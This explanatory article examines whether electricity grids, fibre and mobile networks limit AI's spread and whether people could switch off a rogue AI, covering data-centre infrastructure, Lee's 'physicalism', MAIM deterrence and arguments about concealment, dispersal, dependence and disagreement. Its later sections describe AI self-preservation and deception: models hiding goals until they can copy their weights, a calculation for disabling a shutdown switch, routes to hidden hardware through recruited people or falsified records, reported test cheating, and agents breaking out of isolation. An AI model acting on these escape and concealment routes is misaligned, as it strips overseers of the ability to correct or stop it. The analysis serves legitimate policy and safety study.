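# Whether power grids, fibre and cellular networks limit the spread of AI

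## What AI needs from power grids and networks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that run on specialised chips, mostly in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The chips need a steady electricity supply, and people reach the AI systems over fibre-optic cable and radio. Some writers conclude that AI can spread only as far as power grids and networks allow, and that people could stop an AI by cutting its power or connections. Others argue that computing equipment is too scattered, has too many backup network routes and power sources, and matters too much to its users for anyone to switch it off.

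In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an explainer for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) puts the number of people using ChatGPT at roughly 1 billion a week in June 2026. AI computing worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand.

### One request, from a phone to a data centre and back

Suppose someone on a train types a question into a chatbot app. The phone breaks the question into packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and sends them by radio to a nearby mobile mast. The mast runs on electricity from the local grid, often with batteries for short failures. A fibre-optic cable, or in remote places a microwave link, connects it to the phone company's own network. From here on nearly everything travels as light through glass. (At home the question would skip the mast and go over Wi-Fi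 into a local fibre or copper line.)

The phone company's network does not reach the AI company's computers, so one network has to hand the packets to another. Many of these handovers happen at internet exchange points, where separate networks connect to exchange traffic, though large companies also connect privately. Google, for example, owns much of the chain behind its chatbot, Gemini. Google says its network meets the rest of the internet at over 100 interconnection facilities. The outer part of the network, by Google's account, receives the user's request at whichever location gives the shortest delay and passes it to the nearest Google data centre. According to Google Cloud's *Modern network for AI-era applications and workloads*, the whole network has 7.75 million kilometres of fibre on land and under the sea and connects to more than 5,700 internet providers and partner networks.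 With that many connections, packets usually have more than one possible route.

If the data centre is on another continent, the packets will almost certainly cross the ocean in a submarine cable. Such cables carry 97–98% of intercontinental internet traffic, according to the Internet Society's *Enhancing the Resilience of Submarine Internet Infrastructure* (2025). The OECD's *Communication network resilience is a strategic imperative* (2025) gives a figure of more than 99% of all internet traffic, but much traffic never crosses a sea, so the Internet Society's narrower figure is safer. TeleGeography's *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?* (Burdette, 2026) counts 607 cable systems in service, with another 102 planned. Only 14 of them cross the Atlantic. Satellites carry a small share of the traffic. They matter most where there is no mast or cable, or while a cable is broken, and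 they generally relay their traffic to a ground station that itself depends on fibre.

Inside the data centre, routers and load balancers send the question to a server with spare capacity. A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, and those that run AI contain several graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which can do many calculations at once. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot answer takes around 100 trillion calculations. The answer then returns to the train by a similar route. A 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

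*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University paper on power supplies for AI servers, describes how electricity reaches the chips at a typical large site. The utility delivers it at 13,800 volts, and a substation on the site lowers the voltage. The electricity then passes through batteries, which take over the moment the grid fails, and through distribution units to the racks, the refrigerator-sized frames that hold the servers. It reaches the chips at about one volt. Generators supply power during longer failures, but both the batteries and the generators can run a site for only a limited time.

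Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, but power stations can change their output only so fast. Even a quick gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, according to Jensen and colleagues. A large data centre that switches on or off in an instant is therefore a problem for everyone else on the same grid.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. In modern AI data centres, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates, absorbs the heat and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors. Without cooling, the chips have to slow down or stop, however much power is available. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, breaks down the electricity use of data centres of all kinds. Servers use around 60% on average, storage about 5% and networking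 equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses from 7% at efficient, very large sites to over 30% at less efficient sites that companies run for themselves.

Communication networks and the energy sector also depend on each other, as the OECD points out. Masts, exchange points and submarine cable landing stations need electricity, and grid operators use communication links to monitor and control their equipment, so a long failure in one can cause a failure in the other.

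### Weights, training and inference

The chips produce an answer by running a trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, explains that today's AI models are neural networks, made of many simple connected processing units, and that each weight is the strength of one connection. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and the file can be copied like any other. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them as open-weight models, which they cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

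Training produces a model's weights, and inference is running the finished model. Answering the question from the train was inference. Training takes far more computation than answering one question. According to Ostrovsky, training a recent leading model took about 10²⁶ calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips. The final training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

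The two also place very different demands on the network. Training begins with weights that are more or less random and adjusts them over and over until the model predicts its training data well. No single chip could get through the work, so the company gives each chip a different batch of the data. From its own batch, each chip computes how the model's error would change if each weight moved a little. Mathematicians call that list of slopes a gradient. The chips then pool their gradients and use the average to correct the weights:

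new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the gradients from N chips, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. No chip can start the next round without the new weights, and the new weights need every gradient in the sum. So one slow chip or one slow cable holds up all the others. (Real systems also divide the model itself among chips, which calls for faster links still.)

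Training chips work in lockstep, alternating between calculating and exchanging results, so their electricity use rises and falls together. In Jensen and colleagues' example, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while the chips calculate and 7 while they exchange results. These exchanges also require very fast network connections. The DGX B300, a recent eight-chip server from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has eight ports of 800 gigabits a second for exchanging data with neighbouring servers. Together, the ports have several thousand times the capacity of a fast household line.

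Inference needs much less communication between chips than training does. Users' questions don't depend on each other, so two copies of the same model on different continents can answer them without exchanging data. If a model is too large for one chip's memory, the chips that share it need fast links, but those links run inside one server or between neighbouring servers.

Tightly linked hardware does not have to be in one building. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a paper on how grid operators could spot AI training in their own measurements, considers single training jobs that run across several campuses. Each campus is on a different substation, and their power draw rises and falls together. Ostrovsky expects more training to be spread across sites. If trends continue, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by the end of the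 decade, more than the roughly 7-gigawatt capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. Companies could get round that limit by connecting distant data centres with fibre.

### From kilowatts to gigawatts

The DGX H100, an eight-chip AI server a generation or so older than the B300, is 36 centimetres high, weighs 130 kilograms and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. That maximum is about what eight American homes use on average.

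A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, enough to run about 98,000 of these servers at 10.2 kilowatts each, or some 784,000 chips, if none of the power went to cooling. The B300 draws 14.5 kilowatts and does more work, and a gigawatt would run about 69,000 of them. Cooling and other overheads also use power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates a site's peak power by multiplying the power of its computers by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. At those ratios, a site with a peak power of one gigawatt could run between 70,000 and 82,000 of the older servers.

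Sites of this size now exist. Epoch AI estimates that the largest it tracks, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing in November 2026, excluding cooling. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. It thinks about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so "about a gigawatt" is more reliable than the exact figure.

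Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts of power. This estimate multiplies the power draw of the chips alone by 2.5 to include the rest of the server and the cooling. The same 30 gigawatts could supply thirty giant sites or a little over two million single servers in ordinary machine rooms, but the scattered servers would be much harder to find and turn off.

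### What a bottleneck is, and three questions it does not settle

A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply, so only more of that input would raise total output. If a site has 50,000 servers but a grid connection big enough for only 30,000, power is the bottleneck. More servers would not increase the site's output, but another 50 megawatts would let thousands of idle servers run. Once the connection can power all 50,000, something else becomes the bottleneck, perhaps the supply of chips.

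Ostrovsky says grid connections have been the bottleneck for AI companies in a hurry to build. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes wider competition for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital, and forecasts that a shortage of the memory used with AI chips will last until at least the end of 2027. The shortages vary from site to site. Our World in Data, a research publication, describes energy as a possible bottleneck that should worry people who want AI to expand.

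All of this is about the expansion of AI. A shortage of electricity for AI does not mean that people can always unplug it. It helps to keep three questions separate.

- Does infrastructure slow the growth of AI? This is about how fast companies can add computing power, and how fast deployment, the use of AI by people and organisations that intend to use it, can follow.
- Does it bound where an AI can run and whom it can reach? This takes in deployment but also spread, the running of an AI on more machines or in more places, whether or not anyone intends it.
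- Does it give people a way to stop an AI that is already running?

A shortage of grid connections slows the growth of AI but doesn't stop systems that are already running. If a utility tells a company that its new campus must wait five years for a connection, the company's older campus keeps its connection, and the models there still answer as many questions as before.

If a ship's anchor cuts the only cable to an island, the islanders lose access to a chatbot hosted abroad, though its data centre keeps running. They can still use an open-weight model on a server on the island, as long as the island has power. If the operator of the older campus turns it off, every model running there stops, but a copy of the same weights in another country keeps running.

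It also matters what people want to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, treats restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities. If a dangerous system already exists, measures aimed at training are less relevant and governments would have to concentrate on inference, which is harder to restrict because it can run on separate machines. The hardest case is a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend, with copies already running around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American think tank RAND, examines drastic remedies for that case, including shutting down the global internet.

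There are broadly three views on whether people could stop an AI by shutting down the infrastructure it runs on. The first is that they could, because every copy needs electricity and equipment that people control and can turn off. The second is that they could not, because the copies can run on too many machines, with too many separate power supplies, in systems that people depend on too much to shut down. The third is that they could only where they had prepared the shutdown beforehand.

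## The view that physical infrastructure keeps AI within human reach

Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to become far more intelligent than people. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, finds it plausible that computers will eventually think as well as people or better, and that millions of copies could then work on improving their own code. But he doubts this would let an AI take over the world. He explained why in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in 2023 shortly after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of that danger.

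Lee calls the people he disagrees with "singularists". They expect the first superintelligent AI, one far more intelligent than any person, to become all-powerful within months or even days, so their main concern is to give it the right goals beforehand. Lee prefers what he calls "physicalism": people should keep firm control of power plants, factories and other physical assets, whatever goals the AIs turn out to have. (Philosophers use the same word for the unrelated view that everything is physical.)

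### Lee's argument

Lee starts from the premise that power over the world requires manpower, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence. His main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb, but he couldn't build one alone. Building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the first bombs.

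Lee adds that a rogue AI would begin with none of these resources. He returns to this point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. He contrasts this with chess, which people who expect an AI takeover often cite because computers have beaten the best humans at it for decades. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Governments and companies could also ask other AI systems for advice, so a rogue AI would have to outwit people who had nearly equal machines helping them.

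Lee thinks an AI could trick some people into sending it money or giving away secrets. But he argues that it would need people who work for it secretly for months or years, and he finds it hard to see how a program with no friends or family, which can't meet anyone in person, would inspire that loyalty. His argument is more convincing for building a secret weapon, which may well take loyal conspirators, than for renting servers. Renting them takes only money and an account, and the company need not know that its customer is an AI.

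Lee's next premise is that people keep the infrastructure running. Large staffs constantly repair the systems behind electricity, mobile networks and online services, even though these look automatic to their users. Lee writes that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, and so would any AI that depended on it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Lee and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. They disagree about how soon machines could do that work.

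This dependence would give an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it doesn't by itself give the workers a way to stop the AI. A technician who repairs a fibre cable restores service to every customer on it, including any rogue AI on a rented server. To use this dependence to control the AI, people would have to know which machines it was using and be willing to do without them.

Lee concludes that limiting the harm a hostile AI can do is easier than preventing such AIs from existing. He recommends protecting power plants and pipelines from hackers, and he repeats a cybersecurity expert's advice to "air gap" the most critical systems by running them on a physically separate network controlled by workers on site. He also urges caution about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and military drones, because they could give an AI the physical power it lacks.

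### Three attacks and what Lee infers from them

The obvious way for an AI to get around these physical limits is hacking. An AI that took over a power plant's computers would control the plant without needing hands. When Lee asked the same expert, from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, for the most important recent attacks of this kind, the expert named three from the previous 15 years.

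In 2010 a computer worm, probably released by the US or Israeli government, infected systems linked to Iran's nuclear programme and slowed its enrichment of uranium. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia broke into computers that controlled part of Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to about 200,000 people. Utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol from Texas to the southeastern United States, and demanded a ransom. The pipeline shut down for a few days, and some states ran short of fuel.

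Lee found the list reassuring. He wrote that such attacks would be "a nuisance rather than an existential threat" even if AI made them 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging.

Three attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so 100 times as many would be 20 a year. An attack ten times as damaging as the one in Ukraine might leave 2 million people without power for a few hours, or 200,000 for a day or more. Twenty such attacks a year, spread around the world, would be expensive and sometimes deadly, but governments and economies would survive them.

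But the calculation depends on the attacks being spread out. Utility crews in Ukraine could bypass the computers because the rest of the country still worked. Twenty attacks in one country in one week could do much more damage than the same twenty over a year, since each failure would make the others harder to repair. Lee also picked the numbers 100 and 10 to be generous and didn't derive them from anything.

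### The attacks of 2026

Three years later there is some evidence to set against Lee's guess. In July 2026 hackers attacked water systems in several American states. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said more than 100 systems were targeted that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). State officials told McLaughlin (2026) that more than 30 systems were attacked in Minnesota late that month (*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves, where utilities had connected them to the internet. Some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

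In August five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water utilities, emphasizes that the agencies considered the threat active rather than theoretical. The warning doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the July attacks.

Hackers linked to Iran also shut down a British power plant for four days, according to *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026). The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply, and *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes the disruption from all these attacks as limited so far.

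The 2026 attacks are consistent with Lee's inference about damage. None did as much harm as the loss of power in Ukraine, and some of the water utilities coped much as the Ukrainian crews had, by running the equipment themselves. His inference about frequency looks weaker. An industrial security specialist told Sabin that attackers once had to buy the controllers or study their manuals before they could do much with them, and that with AI they now need much less time and expertise. If such attacks were rare before 2023 partly because few people knew how to carry them out, their past number is a poor guide to the future. Attacks on more than 100 targets in a single month are also much closer to the simultaneous attack that Lee's multiplication leaves out.

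A test by the security company Frenos gives some idea of how fast the skill is spreading. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. These were plans on paper, and carrying one out against a working plant is harder. But Frenos used a simple set-up, and its co-founder thinks better tools would have raised the scores.

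In December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) describes breaches and stolen data but no physical damage.

The 2026 attacks also show that much of Lee's argument depends on precautions people may not take. He had advised keeping critical controllers off the internet, but the July hackers found many that were connected. The US Environmental Protection Agency had tried to require water utilities to take basic security measures, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

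### Why large data centres are hard to hide

Lee's argument is about what an AI would need to act on the world, while a separate argument starts from the machines it runs on. The most advanced AI, usually called frontier AI, needs sites so large that they are easy to find, even from satellite images. Putting the servers underground would hide the building, but a site with a gigawatt of computing would still have to release about a gigawatt of heat somewhere.

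A government that knows where a site is can order the owner to shut it down, or order the utility and network companies to disconnect it. If the site is in another country, the government can try sabotage or, in the extreme case, a missile strike.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this vulnerability in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt is a former head of Google. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics with roughly the following argument.

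A country that alone had superintelligent AI might develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threat is credible because the hardware costs billions of dollars, sits in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and depends on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Security at most AI companies is also lax. A government that expects sabotage has a reason to avoid the riskiest research and to let others inspect its work.

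Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research for their successors without human involvement. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages its rival's project before it is finished, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it.

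One critic, David Abecassis, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, points out that states can't easily observe each other's AI development. This is a serious problem for the argument from size, because a satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment but can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. To learn what the chips are doing, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spies, and eventually on inspections and devices that verify where chips are.

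Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter states at all. A state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend money and effort protecting its sites, which would slow it down. That is a good reply, but it means the threat may only delay a project rather than prevent it. The threat also gives governments a reason to scatter or bury their hardware, and the more they do so, the less of it their rivals can see and hit.

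MAIM is also aimed at a project that someone is running in a known place, so it offers little protection against copies of the weights that are already somewhere else.

### The strong claim and the modest one

These limits can support the strong conclusion that no AI could escape them, so people will always be able to stop it as long as they control the power plants, cables and factories. A more modest conclusion is that the limits give people more time to act and cap the size of an unwanted AI operation.

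Lee's claim is conditional, though it can sound like the strong claim. He accepts that capable robots could make a takeover more plausible in a few decades, but argues that people would have time to change course before then. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim only that dangerous projects can be held off for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable.

Physical infrastructure can considerably limit the scale at which a rogue AI operates. Suppose one secretly obtained 1,000 of the older eight-chip servers described earlier. At full load they would draw about 10 megawatts, or 1% of the electricity used for computing at the New Carlisle site. The AI would have 8,000 chips, while companies train leading models on hundreds of thousands. It might run many copies of itself, but it would struggle to train a much better successor. How much harm it could do at that size depends on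 how much hardware a capable model needs.

Several of the premises are matters of fact that evidence can test:

- how many people power plants and networks need, and which of their jobs machines can already do;
- how much hardware a capable AI needs, and how much of the world's supply sits in a few large sites;
- whether a data centre really stops when someone cuts its power or connections;
- whether operators can get physical systems working again by hand after an attack, as they did in Ukraine.

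Other premises are much harder to test in advance. Nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligent AI would be, or whether it could invent a technology that removed its need for human workers. Cotra takes the second possibility seriously, and suggests that the technology might be tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee expects any such invention to require slow real-world experiments, and thinks it could take decades. The strong claim fails if he is wrong about either persuasion or invention. The modest claim could still be true, because the limits would apply to an AI for as long as it depended on people.

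## The view that no one can count on pulling the plug

President Trump has said of AI systems that people "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Those who disagree accept that a server stops when it loses power, but they doubt that people can count on completing the steps that come first: noticing the danger, finding every machine involved, accepting the loss of whatever else those machines do, and getting enough other people to go along. They doubt each step for a different reason, discussed under the headings concealment, dispersal, dependence and disagreement, and any of these arguments can fail while the others hold.

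Much of this also applies to systems other than AI. Six properties can make any system hard to switch off, and one may be enough if it is strong.

| Property | How it gets in the way | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Acting early; quicker ways to shut down servers |
| Invisibility | Nobody sees how powerful it has become, or what harm it will do | Research into how AI models work inside; keeping systems nobody understands out of high-stakes jobs |
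| Redundancy | No single failure stops it, and engineers design online services this way on purpose | No clear remedy |
| Dependence | Stopping it hurts people who rely on it, so they resist | Keeping alternatives in working order |
| Defence | It can strike back or deter an attack, using weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection | Keeping weapons out of its control; better computer security |
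| Growth | It spreads faster than people can remove it | Protecting the resources it would use to spread |

Early warning and fast reaction can partly substitute for each other, so people who see a threat years ahead can react slowly.

### Concealment

According to this view, an AI capable enough to be dangerous could also hide the danger. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a short version of the argument. It supposes that a smarter-than-human AI has a goal its developers would object to, and realises they would turn it off if they knew. The AI therefore behaves well until it can copy itself out of the company's control. By the time the operators notice, its code is already running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

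A program doesn't need a fear of death to resist being turned off. Suppose finishing a task is worth V to an AI, people will otherwise turn it off first with probability p, and disabling the switch costs it c. An AI that simply maximises value will disable the switch whenever

p × V > c

If a task is worth 100 to an AI and the chance of being turned off is 10%, the AI gains by disabling the switch whenever the downside of doing so is less than 10. Developers could add a penalty for disobedience, but a valuable enough task would outweigh any finite penalty. Open resistance would also alert people, so such an AI does better to wait until it is likely to succeed.

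*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how societies halt dangerous machines, reviews related formal results. Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary scale of value cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never allowed. Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even when they must give up something they value to do so. These theorems concern idealised agents and don't establish whether a particular AI has stable goals of this kind. The argument also depends on AIs being dishonest, and there is some evidence of this. Perez cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it, though the testers caught them.

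The main weakness of the argument is that AI systems will probably try to escape before they are good at it, and a failed attempt warns everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the warnings have already come. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* page, companies have repeatedly observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, and each time found a reason to dismiss it, either that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived.

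People can also stop an AI without knowing what it is or what it is for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other, but Perez recounts that they found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and broke out onto the open internet. There, 700 of them compromised the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

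So an escaping AI has to hide from everyone whose computers it touches, as well as from its developer, which is much harder and weakens the argument. But the developer found out last, and an AI that quietly rented a server would have given a victim like Hugging Face nothing to detect. Of the four arguments, the one about concealment depends most on superhuman ability. An AI about as good as a skilled human hacker would sometimes get caught, and the argument holds only if people hardly ever catch the AI in time.

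### Dispersal

The next argument is that no single plug would shut off copies running in many places. It assumes that people or AIs can copy a model easily, that a copy can run on modest hardware, and that this hardware belongs to many owners in many countries.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run a leading model, however many it took to train. The weights of the best open-weight models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Many copies exist even without theft, because developers train on many copies at once and save many more during training. Barnett concludes that a company that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to another country that it had deleted every copy.

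Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, explains in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that whoever deployed an AI agent can normally halt it by denying it computing power. But if the AI has spread as a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, he says people would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". Any copy they missed could reinfect the cleaned machines.

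Stolen computers are unreliable in the long term, though, because their owners may notice the AIs and wipe the machines. A group of AIs that wanted to be safe from shutdown would need hardware that nobody else could turn off, which it might get in several ways.

- The AIs could recruit people, using money, deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of good treatment later. Those people would rent the servers and buy the land, so on paper everything would have a human owner.
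- They could stay in the company's own data centre and falsify the records, so that the servers appeared to be doing customers' work.
- They could win the protection of a government, or take over enough military equipment to defend a site.

Once they had a base, the AIs could earn money and buy more hardware. If the base grew large enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack a small country with a capable army. Governments might also still be arguing about how serious the threat was.

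This story doesn't require AIs that are far cleverer than people, because numbers can make up for brilliance. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

in total. That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for a year each. Both inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. With 10²⁶ calculations, roughly what a recent leading model took to train, it falls to about 30,000 copies. That is the difference between the workforce of a large country and that of a single big company. Either way the copies would be running on the developer's hardware, and a runaway AI would have to find its own.

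The dispersal argument is most open to attack on a point Barnett accepts, that the vast majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Turning those off would stop most copies of the AIs, wherever the rest were hiding. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, RAND's Michael Vermeer calls a local cutoff "technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible, and thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly says that shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres, but that finding one may be impossible if it runs on home computers or on a botnet, a large set of hijacked computers under one controller.

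Dispersal is therefore a strong argument against eradication (removing every working copy) but a much weaker one against containment (keeping an AI from spreading or acting). Barnett answers that a small share of the world's chips can still be a dangerous quantity, and that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

### Dependence

Both of these arguments involve an AI that escapes from its owners. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series that gives the views of individual writers, describes an AI that doesn't need to escape. On this account, it doesn't have to seize the power grid, the banks or the internet, because people will willingly connect it to all of them. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Once people have savings like that, they make plans that depend on them.

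Competition puts cautious firms at a disadvantage. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good AIs. One has a team study every trade the AI recommends before making it, and the other makes the trades immediately. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm earns far more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. The most capable AI will also tend to be the one connected to the most things. If any AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone, it will probably already be running a good part of the economy.

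Once people depend on an AI system, it is very hard to remove. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, nobody will think of removing it as a return to normal, because 100 more people will die each week. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to turn a system off and still find it hard to do so because it has no other way to get the work done. Affection may matter too. Barnett expects some of the public support for continued AI development to come from people who use AI as a companion.

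Nothing here requires a superhuman AI, or even one with goals of its own. The AI only has to be useful.

But depending on AI is different from depending on one particular model. Suppose the hospital's previous model saved 190 patients a week. Going back to it would mean ten more deaths a week rather than a hundred, which is terrible but might be bearable in an emergency. MIRI's essay points out that AI is making it cheaper to replace software, and treats this as a reason people will keep moving to stronger systems. It would also help them move back to a safer one.

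Whether people can fall back on another model depends on how the shutdown is carried out. If a company withdraws one model, its customers can switch to another. If somebody cuts the power to a data centre, everything on the site stops, including the older models. Papernot worries that as institutions put AI into more of what they do, cutting off computing power will also halt all their legitimate uses. A fallback would also be useless if it had the same fault as the model it replaced. So dependence is a better argument against cutting power and connections than against switching off a single system.

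### Disagreement

Even if a shutdown were physically possible and worth the harm it would cause, people would have to agree to it. MIRI's essay illustrates this difficulty using the sequels to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which humanity removes a threat by briefly shutting down the network that links its planets. The public hears the plan, accepts it and carries it out within months. The essay describes this as harder to believe than the faster-than-light communication.

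No authority has the trust of both the American left and right, let alone of Europe, Russia and China. Experts would disagree about whether a given AI was dangerous, and some reasonable person would always say that one more step was safe. The author calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", because it is physically possible but nobody should expect it to happen.

According to the essay, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off all electric power in the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. The essay implies that if people would not accept two minutes without power, they would hardly accept days without the internet over a threat many of them did not believe in.

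Hoover's *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931) gives a somewhat different reason for the decision. Hoover mentions a suggestion to turn off the current at the generating plants, without naming who made it. He inquired and learned that this would be "a great peril to life" because fire protection, water supply, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity, which Edison's son confirmed. Hoover doesn't mention public protest or lost production. He instead asked people to turn off their own lights for a minute the next evening, at 10 o'clock on the east coast and 7 on the west.

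This evidence suggests that the story shows dependence on electricity more than disagreement. Nearly everyone wanted to honour Edison, and the plan failed because it would have killed people. The story is also weak evidence about emergencies, since no sensible government would risk lives for a tribute. The essay accepts that a real threat is a stronger motive, but argues that it only motivates people who believe in it.

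In September 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments might have to make kill switches compulsory. The British government rejected calls for one, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Trump dismissed fears that AI could end humanity as a hoax. Vermeer told Hall that even where a switch is trivial to build, companies have an incentive not to use it, because a company that shuts down its system loses business to competitors.

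Past incidents suggest that inaction is common. Perez had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 recorded cases of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. In cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, people often had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles and robots, people mostly had no practical way to intervene. People were more likely to stop systems that were more autonomous, so the overall figure may overstate how often they would fail to stop a rogue AI.

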